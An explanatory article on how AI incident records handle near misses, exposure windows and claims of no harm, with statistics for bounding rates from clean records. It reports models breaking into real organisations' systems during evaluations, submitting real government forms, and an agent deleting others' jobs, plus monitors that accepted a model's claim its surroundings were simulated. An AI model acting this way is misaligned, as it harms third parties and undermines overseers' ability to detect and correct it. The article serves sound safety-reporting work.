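# Near Misses and Exposure Windows in AI Incident Reporting

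## What near misses and exposure windows are

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which AI systems went wrong, so that developers, regulators and the public can learn from them or hold someone responsible. Most of the records concern harm, such as a fraud or the deletion of a company's code, and near misses and exposure windows are mostly left out. A near miss is a chain of events that could have caused a particular harm but stopped before it did. An exposure window is a period during which a safeguard was missing or a system was open, whether or not anything happened as a result. Aviation has collected reports of near misses since the 1970s. Whether AI developers should do the same became an active policy question in 2026, after several of them disclosed that models had acted outside their test environments.

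### One case from start to finish

An invented case shows how the terms fit together. A company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a filter blocks any reply that gives a dose above the safe maximum. On 3 March an engineer installing an update switches the filter off by mistake. Nobody notices until 31 March, when a colleague sees that the filter has blocked nothing for four weeks and turns it back on. The company searches its stored conversations for replies that the filter would have blocked. It keeps conversations for only fourteen days, so it can search back only to 17 March. It finds sixty replies that give too high a dose. One of the sixty users wrote back the next day to say that a pharmacist had corrected the dose. The other fifty-nine never wrote again, no one has complained, and the company announces that it has found no harm.

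The missing filter is an exposure, meaning a condition that made harm possible, whether or not anyone encountered it. The exposure window lasted 28 days, from when the gap opened to when it closed. The search through old conversations is a look-back review. The dose that the pharmacist corrected is a near miss, because events had begun to lead towards an overdose and the pharmacist stopped them. If the user had swallowed the tablets and fallen ill, this would have been an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. The company has no confirmed harm, which is harm that someone has found and can trace to the event.

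The term "hazard" covers both near misses and exposure windows. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. OECD staff had first compared more than thirty frameworks and laws. Under these definitions, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. The paper classes near misses as hazards, so the missing filter and the corrected dose both count as hazards, although the filter was a condition and the dose was something that happened to a person.

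Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish conditions from events. They define a hazard as a condition or capability within a system. A "situation", which is close to what exposure means here, arises when the system is in an environment where it could cause harm. They describe situations as "incidents waiting to happen". Near misses and harm events are occurrences, and Wei and Heim call both incidents, a broader use of the word than the OECD's. People can discover events through their effects, but they will find a condition that has not yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone only if they look for it.

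Medicine also separates near misses from no-harm incidents. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, builds on World Health Organization (WHO) terms, in which a near miss never reached the patient and a no-harm incident reached the patient but did no damage. The chatbot case falls into a different category in each vocabulary.

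| What happened | Term as defined above | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Wei and Heim | WHO-based medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off, no bad reply yet | exposure | hazard | situation | near miss |
| Bad dose shown, pharmacist corrects it | near miss | hazard | near miss | near miss |
| Bad dose taken, no ill effect | near miss | hazard | near miss | no-harm incident |
| Bad dose taken, user falls ill | incident | incident | harm event | harmful incident |

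The reason the chain stopped also matters. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a survey of health workers in Uganda, defines a near miss as an error that fails to do harm "because of chance or because it is intercepted". The pharmacist's correction is some evidence that a second check works. A user who took a double dose and tolerated it was only lucky, and the next user to take one may be harmed.

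A real near miss became public in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the AI company Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

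Nobody has settled whether that is one near miss or twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two such questions among the field's unsolved problems: when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. The sixty bad doses raise the same difficulty, and any total of near misses depends on how it is resolved.

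### Two meanings of exposure

In statistics and insurance, however, exposure often means the amount of activity during which harm could have occurred. Road-safety researchers count deaths per mile driven, and the miles are the exposure. Readers can easily confuse this meaning with the open condition, because "28 days of exposure" could refer to either. A clearer name for the amount of activity is the denominator, which is the number of opportunities for harm (runs, conversations, users or days) that the event count is divided by.

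The length of a window is a poor guide to its denominator. A one-hour gap in a busy service may offer more chances for harm than a month-long gap in a system that hardly anyone uses. Even with good usage figures, a reporter must choose which conversations to count. Suppose the chatbot held 400,000 conversations during the 28 days, half of them from 17 March onwards, and that 4,500 of that later half touched on a dose. Sixty bad replies in the later 200,000 conversations is a rate of 3 in 10,000, while sixty in the 4,500 where a bad dose could have come up is 1 in 75. Both rates are correct, but they give very different impressions of the fault. Dividing sixty by all 400,000 would be a mistake, because the company had already deleted the first half and could not count the bad replies in it.

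### Three meanings of "no harm"

"No harm occurred", "nobody found any harm" and "nobody could have found any" are different claims, and in the example each applies to different users. The company can say that the user whose pharmacist stepped in did not overdose. For the other fifty-nine users, it can say only that it found no overdose in their conversations, because an overdose at home would not normally show up in a chat log. For users from 3 to 16 March, a search could not have found any harm because the records no longer existed.

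Medical record-keepers faced this problem well before AI developers did. In WHO's classification of patient-safety incidents, the lowest grade of harm covers both patients who had no symptoms and patients in whom nobody detected any. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, reviewed 21 schemes for grading harm and found that only eight allowed for some uncertainty about the outcome. Their replacement has a category for events that ran their full course without causing harm. Their example, which is effectively an exposure window, is a patient on azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, who missed routine blood monitoring for several months and came to no harm. A second category covers harm averted by someone's action, as when a receptionist issued a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one and the pharmacist,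 who knew the patient, corrected it. Another covers reports with too little information to judge. Coders may not infer anything that a report does not state, so the fifty-nine silent users would go in this last category.

The detection probability is the chance that someone would have noticed a harm if it had occurred. The lower it is, the less reassuring it is that nobody found any harm. There is reason to think it has often been low for AI systems. In the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models compromised the systems of another AI company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar, previously unreported events at other firms. Some of those firms had therefore had clean records only because nobody had looked for such events or nobody had disclosed them. Automated monitoring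 only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Harm on one scale, near miss on another

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach caused Hugging Face actual harm. The OECD's category of harm to property includes financial and reputational damage to organisations, and the website Globaia classes the case as an incident in the OECD's sense because the models compromised real systems. A California law requires AI developers to report certain safety events, but its definition is based largely on death, injury and catastrophic risk. State officials said the breach fell below the threshold for reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute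 GovAI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reported that the law did not cover the breach. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Measured against deaths, the breach was at most a near miss. An event is a near miss for a given harm only if a path to that harm had begun, and a break-in at a company that hosts models is not obviously the first step towards a hundred deaths. People will disagree about such paths. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who examined the transcripts of the OpenAI case, wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover (quoted by Globaia). Anyone who calls an event a near miss should therefore name the harm it nearly caused and the people who would have suffered it.

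### The dispute, and what a record is for

Those who want to record events that caused no harm argue that harms are too rare and arrive too late to learn from. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports of harm, which do nothing to prevent the next incident, whereas an account of how someone averted a serious incident might help. There would be many harmless incidents to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm and fewer than 1% in major harm. A 2026 opinion piece in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, objects to the habit of waiting for an attack on power or water supplies before holding hearings. It proposes a weekly meeting where the technical leaders of AI companies and senior security officials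 review incidents and near misses. GovAI's first recommendation is compulsory reporting of near misses.

Sceptics reply that counts of non-harms are noisy, easy to game and expensive to collect. A rising count may reflect more failures, more use or more searching. Counts of harm have this weakness too. Entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, stayed below 100 a year until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025, and Globaia attributes the general rise in documented incidents to both wider deployment and better reporting. The problem is probably worse for near misses, which usually leave no victim to complain. There is also no dependable ratio of near misses to injuries. Safety managers have long repeated a ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, traces this ratio to Heinrich and describes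 it as an estimate that people came to call a law.

The worry is that teams will game the reporting rate, the share of noticed events that get reported outside the team involved. That team usually decides which events count, and loose definitions make it easier to leave some out. Wei and Heim describe how car makers, given unclear requirements by the US road-safety regulator, denied that certain defects were related to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. "Could have caused harm" is a looser test than "defect", so it makes leaving out events easier still.

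England and Wales produce about 100,000 reports of patient-safety incidents a month, too many to investigate one by one. Cooper and colleagues found little evidence that incident reporting systems have reduced harm in health care generally, although they accept that some other high-risk industries seem to have become much safer by learning from failures. AI developers may face similar volumes of reports. Drawing on reporting by the news site Axios, Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour by late September 2026.

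How much these objections matter depends on what the record is for. For learning, one well-described case may be enough. The chatbot company's experience suggests adding an alarm that sounds when a filter has blocked nothing for a day, which is good advice however many bad replies there really were. Early warning, or spotting a new kind of failure before it does damage, needs speed and can tolerate false alarms. The noise matters far more for rate estimation, or working out how often something goes wrong, which an insurer would want to know. That requires a denominator, a definition that stays the same from year to year and some idea of the detection probability.

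Accountability means holding a company responsible for what it did or failed to do, which requires verified facts and a clear threshold. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both accountability and learning, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. The prospect of a penalty could also discourage companies from keeping records in the first place. If the chatbot company expected a penalty for every bad dose in its files, it would have a reason to keep deleting conversations after fourteen days.

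## How an exposure window is found and measured

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an exposure window similar to the chatbot example but far larger. The disclosure is in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which comes out every few months. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations as they happen and block help with making biological weapons. For about eleven months, these classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers for use in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. A post on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same main figures.

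A single setting caused the gap. Traffic from the platforms carried a label meant only for internal use. The label switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no alerts to read.

As a result, several protections failed together. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes its October 2024 plans for four layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of whatever gets through, and a search for new ways around the safeguards. Partners who needed looser settings would be carefully vetted to compensate. On the feedback platforms, the real-time classifiers were off, their flags never reached a reviewer, and outside vendors did the vetting. Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker it plans for.

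### When it opened and when it closed

An exposure has an opening date only relative to a safeguard that someone was relying on. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. Before then, the feedback platforms were no less protected than anything else, so the window opened that month even though nothing on the platforms had changed.

This made the gap hard to spot. When the chatbot company's engineer switched off a working filter, the number of blocked replies fell to zero, and a colleague eventually noticed. On the feedback platforms the number had been zero from the start, so there was no drop to notice. To catch such a gap, a company needs a list of every route by which people can reach its models and some idea of how many blocks to expect on each.

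Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026. Both accounts date the window only by month, so it could have lasted anywhere from 305 to 364 days. That imprecision matters little for a gap this long, but it would make the figure useless for a gap of a few days. Neither account explains how the gap was found, which is a more serious omission. If a routine audit found it, that is some evidence that the audits work, but if someone found it by chance, the audits had presumably been missing it for eleven months.

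The same report describes a shorter case with better timings. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and were using models outside their assigned work. The access path had been open for several weeks. For roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day. According to the company, nobody reached the models' weights (the files that make up a model), customer data or its core networks.

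The ninety-minute response was fast, but it covers only the time from the tip to containment. The contractors had already had access for weeks, and without the tip they would presumably have kept it longer. A record that gives only the response time leaves out most of the exposure window. It should also give the date when the access path began to reach a more dangerous model, because two weeks of access to Mythos Preview is a different exposure from several weeks of access to weaker models.

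### Who passed through it

Roughly 50,000 people had access to the feedback platforms during the eleven months, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, or an average of some 2,660 each. The average is not very informative, because people who rate answers full time probably account for much of the total, and one malicious person could misuse the model with far fewer exchanges. It matters more that the vast majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations, since someone who can only rate a fixed set of answers cannot ask the model for anything.

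The 133 million is also the wrong denominator for the search that followed, because the search counted transcripts, and one transcript may hold many exchanges. Some of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams, and neither account makes clear whether the 133 million includes their conversations. The most useful figure would be the number of conversations that touched on dangerous biology, but neither account gives it.

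### What the records held

Anthropic had lost the classifiers' flags but still had conversations, so it could search them afterward for what the classifiers should have flagged at the time. The two accounts differ slightly on how complete the records were. The Next Web describes a search of every human turn (every message a person sent) in the affected period, while ai.rud.is describes a search of retained transcripts. These are the same search if Anthropic kept every conversation, but if it had deleted some, the review has a gap like the chatbot company's first fourteen days.

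Without a log, even an event with visible damage may stay unexplained. ai.rud.is highlights another episode from the report, in which an AI agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters. The company did not log the AI use of the employee who started the agent, and its automated monitoring did not cover that employee. Staff found out because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the wider damage was an accident and that the agent had meant to clear away just its own jobs, but the company admits that it has no monitoring record to check this.

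### How Anthropic searched

In a look-back review, reviewers first decide which records to search. A quick first pass picks out suspicious records, and people read some or all of them. Finally, someone estimates how much the first pass missed, which is the easiest step to leave out.

For the classifier gap, Anthropic first had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human turns and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They did find what the company calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose content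 had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Sorting by origin is the weakest step. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked much like the other red-teaming questions, most of which staff did not read. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 that the model had flagged, 348 remained unread. Reading those too seems like little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

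The shortness of the conversations is only partly reassuring. Anthropic argues, as ai.rud.is summarises it, that meaningful help with a weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, but people can spread weeks of work over many short conversations. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic argues for keeping data longer because weapons projects may show up only across many requests that each look harmless alone. Neither account mentions anyone linking all the conversations of a single contractor. If meaningful help does take weeks, the review should have examined each person's conversations together rather than as separate transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that it takes weeks, because someone stuck at one point might need only one good answer, which a short conversation could provide.

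Sonnet 5 may have missed some misuse, because it read only what people sent, and an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous reply. Staff could have read a random sample of the transcripts it had passed, but misuse is presumably so rare that even a large sample would probably contain none. Known cases make a better test, and the red-teaming exercises could have supplied them. If Anthropic knows how many of those exercises were meant to obtain biological content, it can work out what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. That share would probably overstate how well Sonnet 5 catches real misuse, since a red-teamer has no reason to disguise a request from a later search, but a low share would be a clear warning. Neither account reports such a test.

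A search for biological misuse also misses other kinds of misuse. After the contractors' misuse of the API key, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. thezvi agrees but thinks the more likely misuse was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. The questions used for distillation can all look harmless.

The review is fairly good evidence against widespread or careless misuse, but rather weak against misuse by one careful person. How far a clean sample of 30 or 62 can limit the true number of cases depends heavily on the detection probability, which nobody has published.

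### What the search of 141,006 runs missed

A first search can miss a lot, as Anthropic found when it repeated another of its look-back reviews. The company began that review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic went back through its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the exercises did provide it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built them.

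The review began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. Staff had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. The two organisations they reached had not noticed anything. Routine monitoring had not caught the incidents either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitor read only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which they occurred.

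Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which, by its description, Claude "could have obtained internet access". That figure is the size of the search, but people have misread it. For example, thezvi took it to mean that models had open, unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Six runs in 141,006 is 1 in 23,501, but the rate among runs with a live connection could be far higher, and the July post does not give the number of such runs.

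Outsiders could not work out the rest from what Anthropic had published. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked, for the second time, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and whose job it was to read them. Network logs record connections independently of what the model wrote. Anthropic had accepted in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

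The July search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records, because of the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

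The discovery changed the dates as well as the count. Until then the earliest known incident was from April, and Casar could write that it had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. January is only the date of the first known break-in. The faulty connection must have existed by then but could be older, and the July post gives no start date for it.

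Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, but this does not rule out milder ones.

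Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but all four came from exercises that the same partner built with the same kind of fault, and Anthropic knew about them before the search began. Other kinds of failure might look different in the records. Multi-stage searches also tend to discard real cases along with false alarms. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the genuine cases in two categories.

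A model used to search for incidents can miss them. Anthropic tested this risk by running some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, over the incident transcripts. The monitors would have missed the incident involving the model Mythos 5, because that model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

Staff had made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), because the models appeared to believe that everything was a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The first account of an exposure window, including its explanation of the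 cause, is best treated as provisional.

### What one gap implies about others

Closing a gap removes a risk, but discovering the gap can also be evidence that others exist. Before April 2026, Anthropic presumably thought it would notice if its biological classifiers were off for tens of thousands of people. It had failed to notice this for eleven months, so its detection was worse than it had assumed, and it may have missed other gaps in the same way. Anthropic draws the same inference, writing of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

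The same report offers some support. thezvi quotes its account of misconfigured filters that let certain transcripts into the training data for several generations of models before anyone noticed. The system and the fault were different, but again a safeguard was failing silently.

The gap also meant that a risk estimate Anthropic had already published was too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, published while the window was open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers among its protections, along with manual vetting of any user exempt from them. At the time, some 50,000 people were exempt in practice, and only their vendors had vetted them. In August the company wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised the February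 rating from very low to low. The correction did not require evidence of misuse, because the earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was missing from part of the system. That rating would have been too low even if every contractor had been honest.

Few outsiders have been able to test any of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can request an external review of these reports but had not done so as of the August edition. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers the August edition's section on misaligned models but not the one on biological weapons. The reviewers worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

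### What a usable record contains

A record of an exposure window should let someone outside the company see how strong the finding of "no harm" is, so it has to list unknown harm separately from no harm found. "No misuse found in 62 transcripts" and "348 transcripts not read" are both useful entries, but a form with a single box for harm would leave out the second. The record also needs a date for each revision, since the number of evaluation incidents rose from three to four within weeks. The table shows such a record for the classifier gap.

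| Field | Entry for the classifier gap |
|---|---|
| Missing safeguard and place | Biological-weapons classifiers, on all human-feedback platforms |
| Harm in question | Help with making a biological weapon |
| Cause | A label for internal traffic switched off the blocking and the logging of flags |
| Opened | May 2025, when the classifiers came into use elsewhere |
| Noticed | By April 2026; press accounts give no exact date or method |
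| Closed | April 2026 |
| People with access | About 50,000, vetted only by outside vendors; most could hold open-ended conversations |
| Traffic | About 133 million exchanges; number touching on dangerous biology unknown |
| Surviving records | Conversations, though possibly not all of them; no classifier flags |
| Search method | Claude Sonnet 5 read the human turns, looking for harmful biological content |
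| Flagged | 1,197 transcripts: 757 from Anthropic's teams, 378 from red-teaming, 62 others |
| Read by staff | All 62 others and 30 red-teaming transcripts |
| Possible misses | Misuse under cover of red-teaming; work spread over many conversations; dangerous replies to innocent-looking questions; misuse unrelated to biology |
| Detection probability | Unknown; press accounts mention no test with known cases |
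| Finding | No clearly concerning misuse; a handful of potentially dual-use conversations; no confirmed harm |
| Earlier statements corrected | February 2026 risk rating, from very low to low |
| Outside check | The trust had requested none by August 2026; METR's review covered a different section |
| Disclosed | 14 August 2026, about four months after closure |

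## What can be inferred from near misses and from zero harms

The classifier gap had no clear misuse in 133 million exchanges, so the observed rate is zero events per exchange. Misuse was still possible, so it makes more sense to ask how high the true rate could have been without making zero clear cases surprising.

### The highest rate that fits a clean record

Suppose that each of n opportunities leads to harm with the same probability p, and that they are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single opportunity passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate at which a clean record would not be surprising is therefore the solution of

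(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% level, but 3/n is good enough once n is above about 30.

Doctors know this shortcut as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later note on that paper, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their operations.

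For 133 million exchanges, the upper bound is 3 in 133 million, or about 1 in 44 million per exchange. For 50,000 people, it is 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000 per person. Both bounds correspond to an expected total of three cases of misuse over the eleven months, because 3/n multiplied by n is always 3. The per-exchange figure looks more reassuring only because exchanges are a smaller unit than people, not because there is more evidence behind it.

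A record of zero harms is strong evidence against common harms but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for tests that put a fixed set of prompts to a model. A model that answers 1 prompt in 100 harmfully has a 0.5% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without a harmful answer. That chance rises to 59.4% if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and to 94.9% if it is 1 in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts to bring the chance below 5% at the lowest of these rates.

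The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. An average of three contractors misusing the models would have been just compatible with finding none, but that is not evidence that three did. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds out of caution can backfire in later calculations. In drug safety, for example, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more frequent than it is. A company deciding how much to spend on a safeguard would do better to state what it believes about the rate, and why, and then work out how far a clean record should change that belief.

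### When some harms would have gone unnoticed

These bounds assume that any misuse would have come to light. If reviewers would notice only a share d of harms, the chance that an opportunity produces a harm they notice is p × d. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/n on p × d, so the upper bound on p is 3/(n·d). If d is 10%, the bound for the contractors rises from 6 in 100,000 to 6 in 10,000. As d approaches zero, the bound becomes too high to be informative, which is why the chatbot company could draw no conclusions about users whose conversations it had deleted.

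The same reasoning limits how many of the 50,000 people could have misused the models without anyone noticing. If reviewers had a 10% chance of spotting each misuser, the limit is 28, the largest number they would have missed entirely more than 5% of the time. The limit is four if the chance was 50%, and one if it was 90%. These limits apply only to these 50,000 people, whereas the rate per person is a prediction about others recruited in the same way.

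*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking two questions of any study that reports no adverse events: how thorough its detection methods were, and how many patients it followed and for how long. AI developers tend to answer the second question in more detail than the first. Kaur makes a similar complaint about tests of the models themselves. Laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish how often their tests bring it out.

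A few known cases give only a loose estimate of d. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known break-ins again, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each case would also find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). On that evidence alone, the search could have been missing half of all cases. To show that it catches at least 95%, it would have to find every one of about 59 known cases, and those cases would have to resemble the unknown ones.

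### Why exchanges are not independent

Exchanges from the same contractor are much alike. Someone who never asks about dangerous biology will produce thousands of harmless exchanges, while someone trying to build a weapon may produce hundreds of harmful ones. After 2,659 exchanges with the same honest person, one more adds almost no information.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of observations in a cluster and ρ measures how alike those observations are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Here each person is a cluster and m is 2,660. Nobody has published a value of ρ for this traffic, but even a small one would greatly reduce the effective sample size.

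| Resemblance within one person's exchanges (ρ) | Effective number of exchanges | Upper bound per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 million | 1 in 44 million |
| 0.01 | 4.8 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

If each person's observations are all alike, the evidence is worth no more than 50,000 independent observations, one for each person. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate when used this way and recommends modelling the clustering directly. The contractors' traffic is also unevenly spread around the average of 2,660, which probably makes the problem worse.

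People are not fully independent of each other either. Contractors at one vendor may do the same tasks, and they all use models with the same weak spots. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions and found that more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. If dangerous failures are concentrated in a few questions like this, a long clean record may mean only that nobody asked those questions.

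### What happens when a capable attacker arrives

A clean record limits the chance that a randomly chosen contractor commits serious misuse. That chance is the probability that the contractor is capable and malicious, multiplied by the probability that such a person would succeed. Neither bound applies to the second probability alone, which is the chance of harm once a capable and malicious person has access.

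Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is a capable attacker. The expected number of attackers among 50,000 contractors is one half, and the chance that there were none is about 61%. Even if the unfiltered model gave every attacker decisive help, and reviewers caught every case, the record would still contain no cases 61% of the time. The bound of 6 in 100,000 is six times the share of attackers, so it places no limit on how often an attacker would succeed.

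The share of attackers isn't fixed either, since an attacker who learned of the gap could have applied for a job with a vendor. Kaur describes the general problem using two distributions of prompts, one in the test and one in real use. Without some assumption connecting them, finding no harm in the test sets no limit on harm in real use, because all the harm may come from prompts that are very rare in the test and common in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, with the caveat that this assumes independent queries and does not model adversarial use.

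Evaluators learn much more about attackers from deliberate attempts to break a safeguard. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a team of testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test looking for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If a team instead succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% of the time against safe ones, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than the first team's single failure.

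A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made only one independent attempt. For the classifier gap, a few dozen independent attempts to get help with a weapon from the unfiltered models would therefore be better evidence of the danger than the 133 million exchanges, though they would not show how likely an attacker was to use the models during the gap.

### Three events in 141,006 runs

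When at least one event has been observed, the calculation gives a lower bound as well as an upper one. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, shows how far chance alone could have moved that figure. If the expected number were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more incidents, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing both numbers by 141,006 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The top of this range is fourteen times the bottom, and the range does not account for any doubts about the data.

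The fourth incident came from a set of runs that the July search had missed. If that set was small, the rate rises to about 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3. That change is well within the original uncertainty. The discovery matters more because it showed that the search can miss incidents, and a Poisson interval accounts only for chance variation in how many occur.

It is also unclear whether to count incidents or runs. The first three incidents involved six runs, but Anthropic explains that four of them were attacks on the same organisation in the same exercise. Counting these as four independent events would exaggerate the evidence, as does counting every exchange from one contractor. Kaur found a similar confusion in the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, an older model. The document reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, although the model had answered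 each prompt five times. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

The denominator is the weakest part of the 2.1 per 100,000 rate, because Anthropic's July post did not give the number of runs with a live connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, the rate among runs where a break-in was possible would be 3 in 1,000. Hours might be a better unit than runs, because a run lasting a few minutes would offer much less opportunity than the runs in the four incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than 1 per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July rate, although the models had behaved no better.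 The July rate is calculated correctly, but it should not be used to predict how often models will attack real systems.

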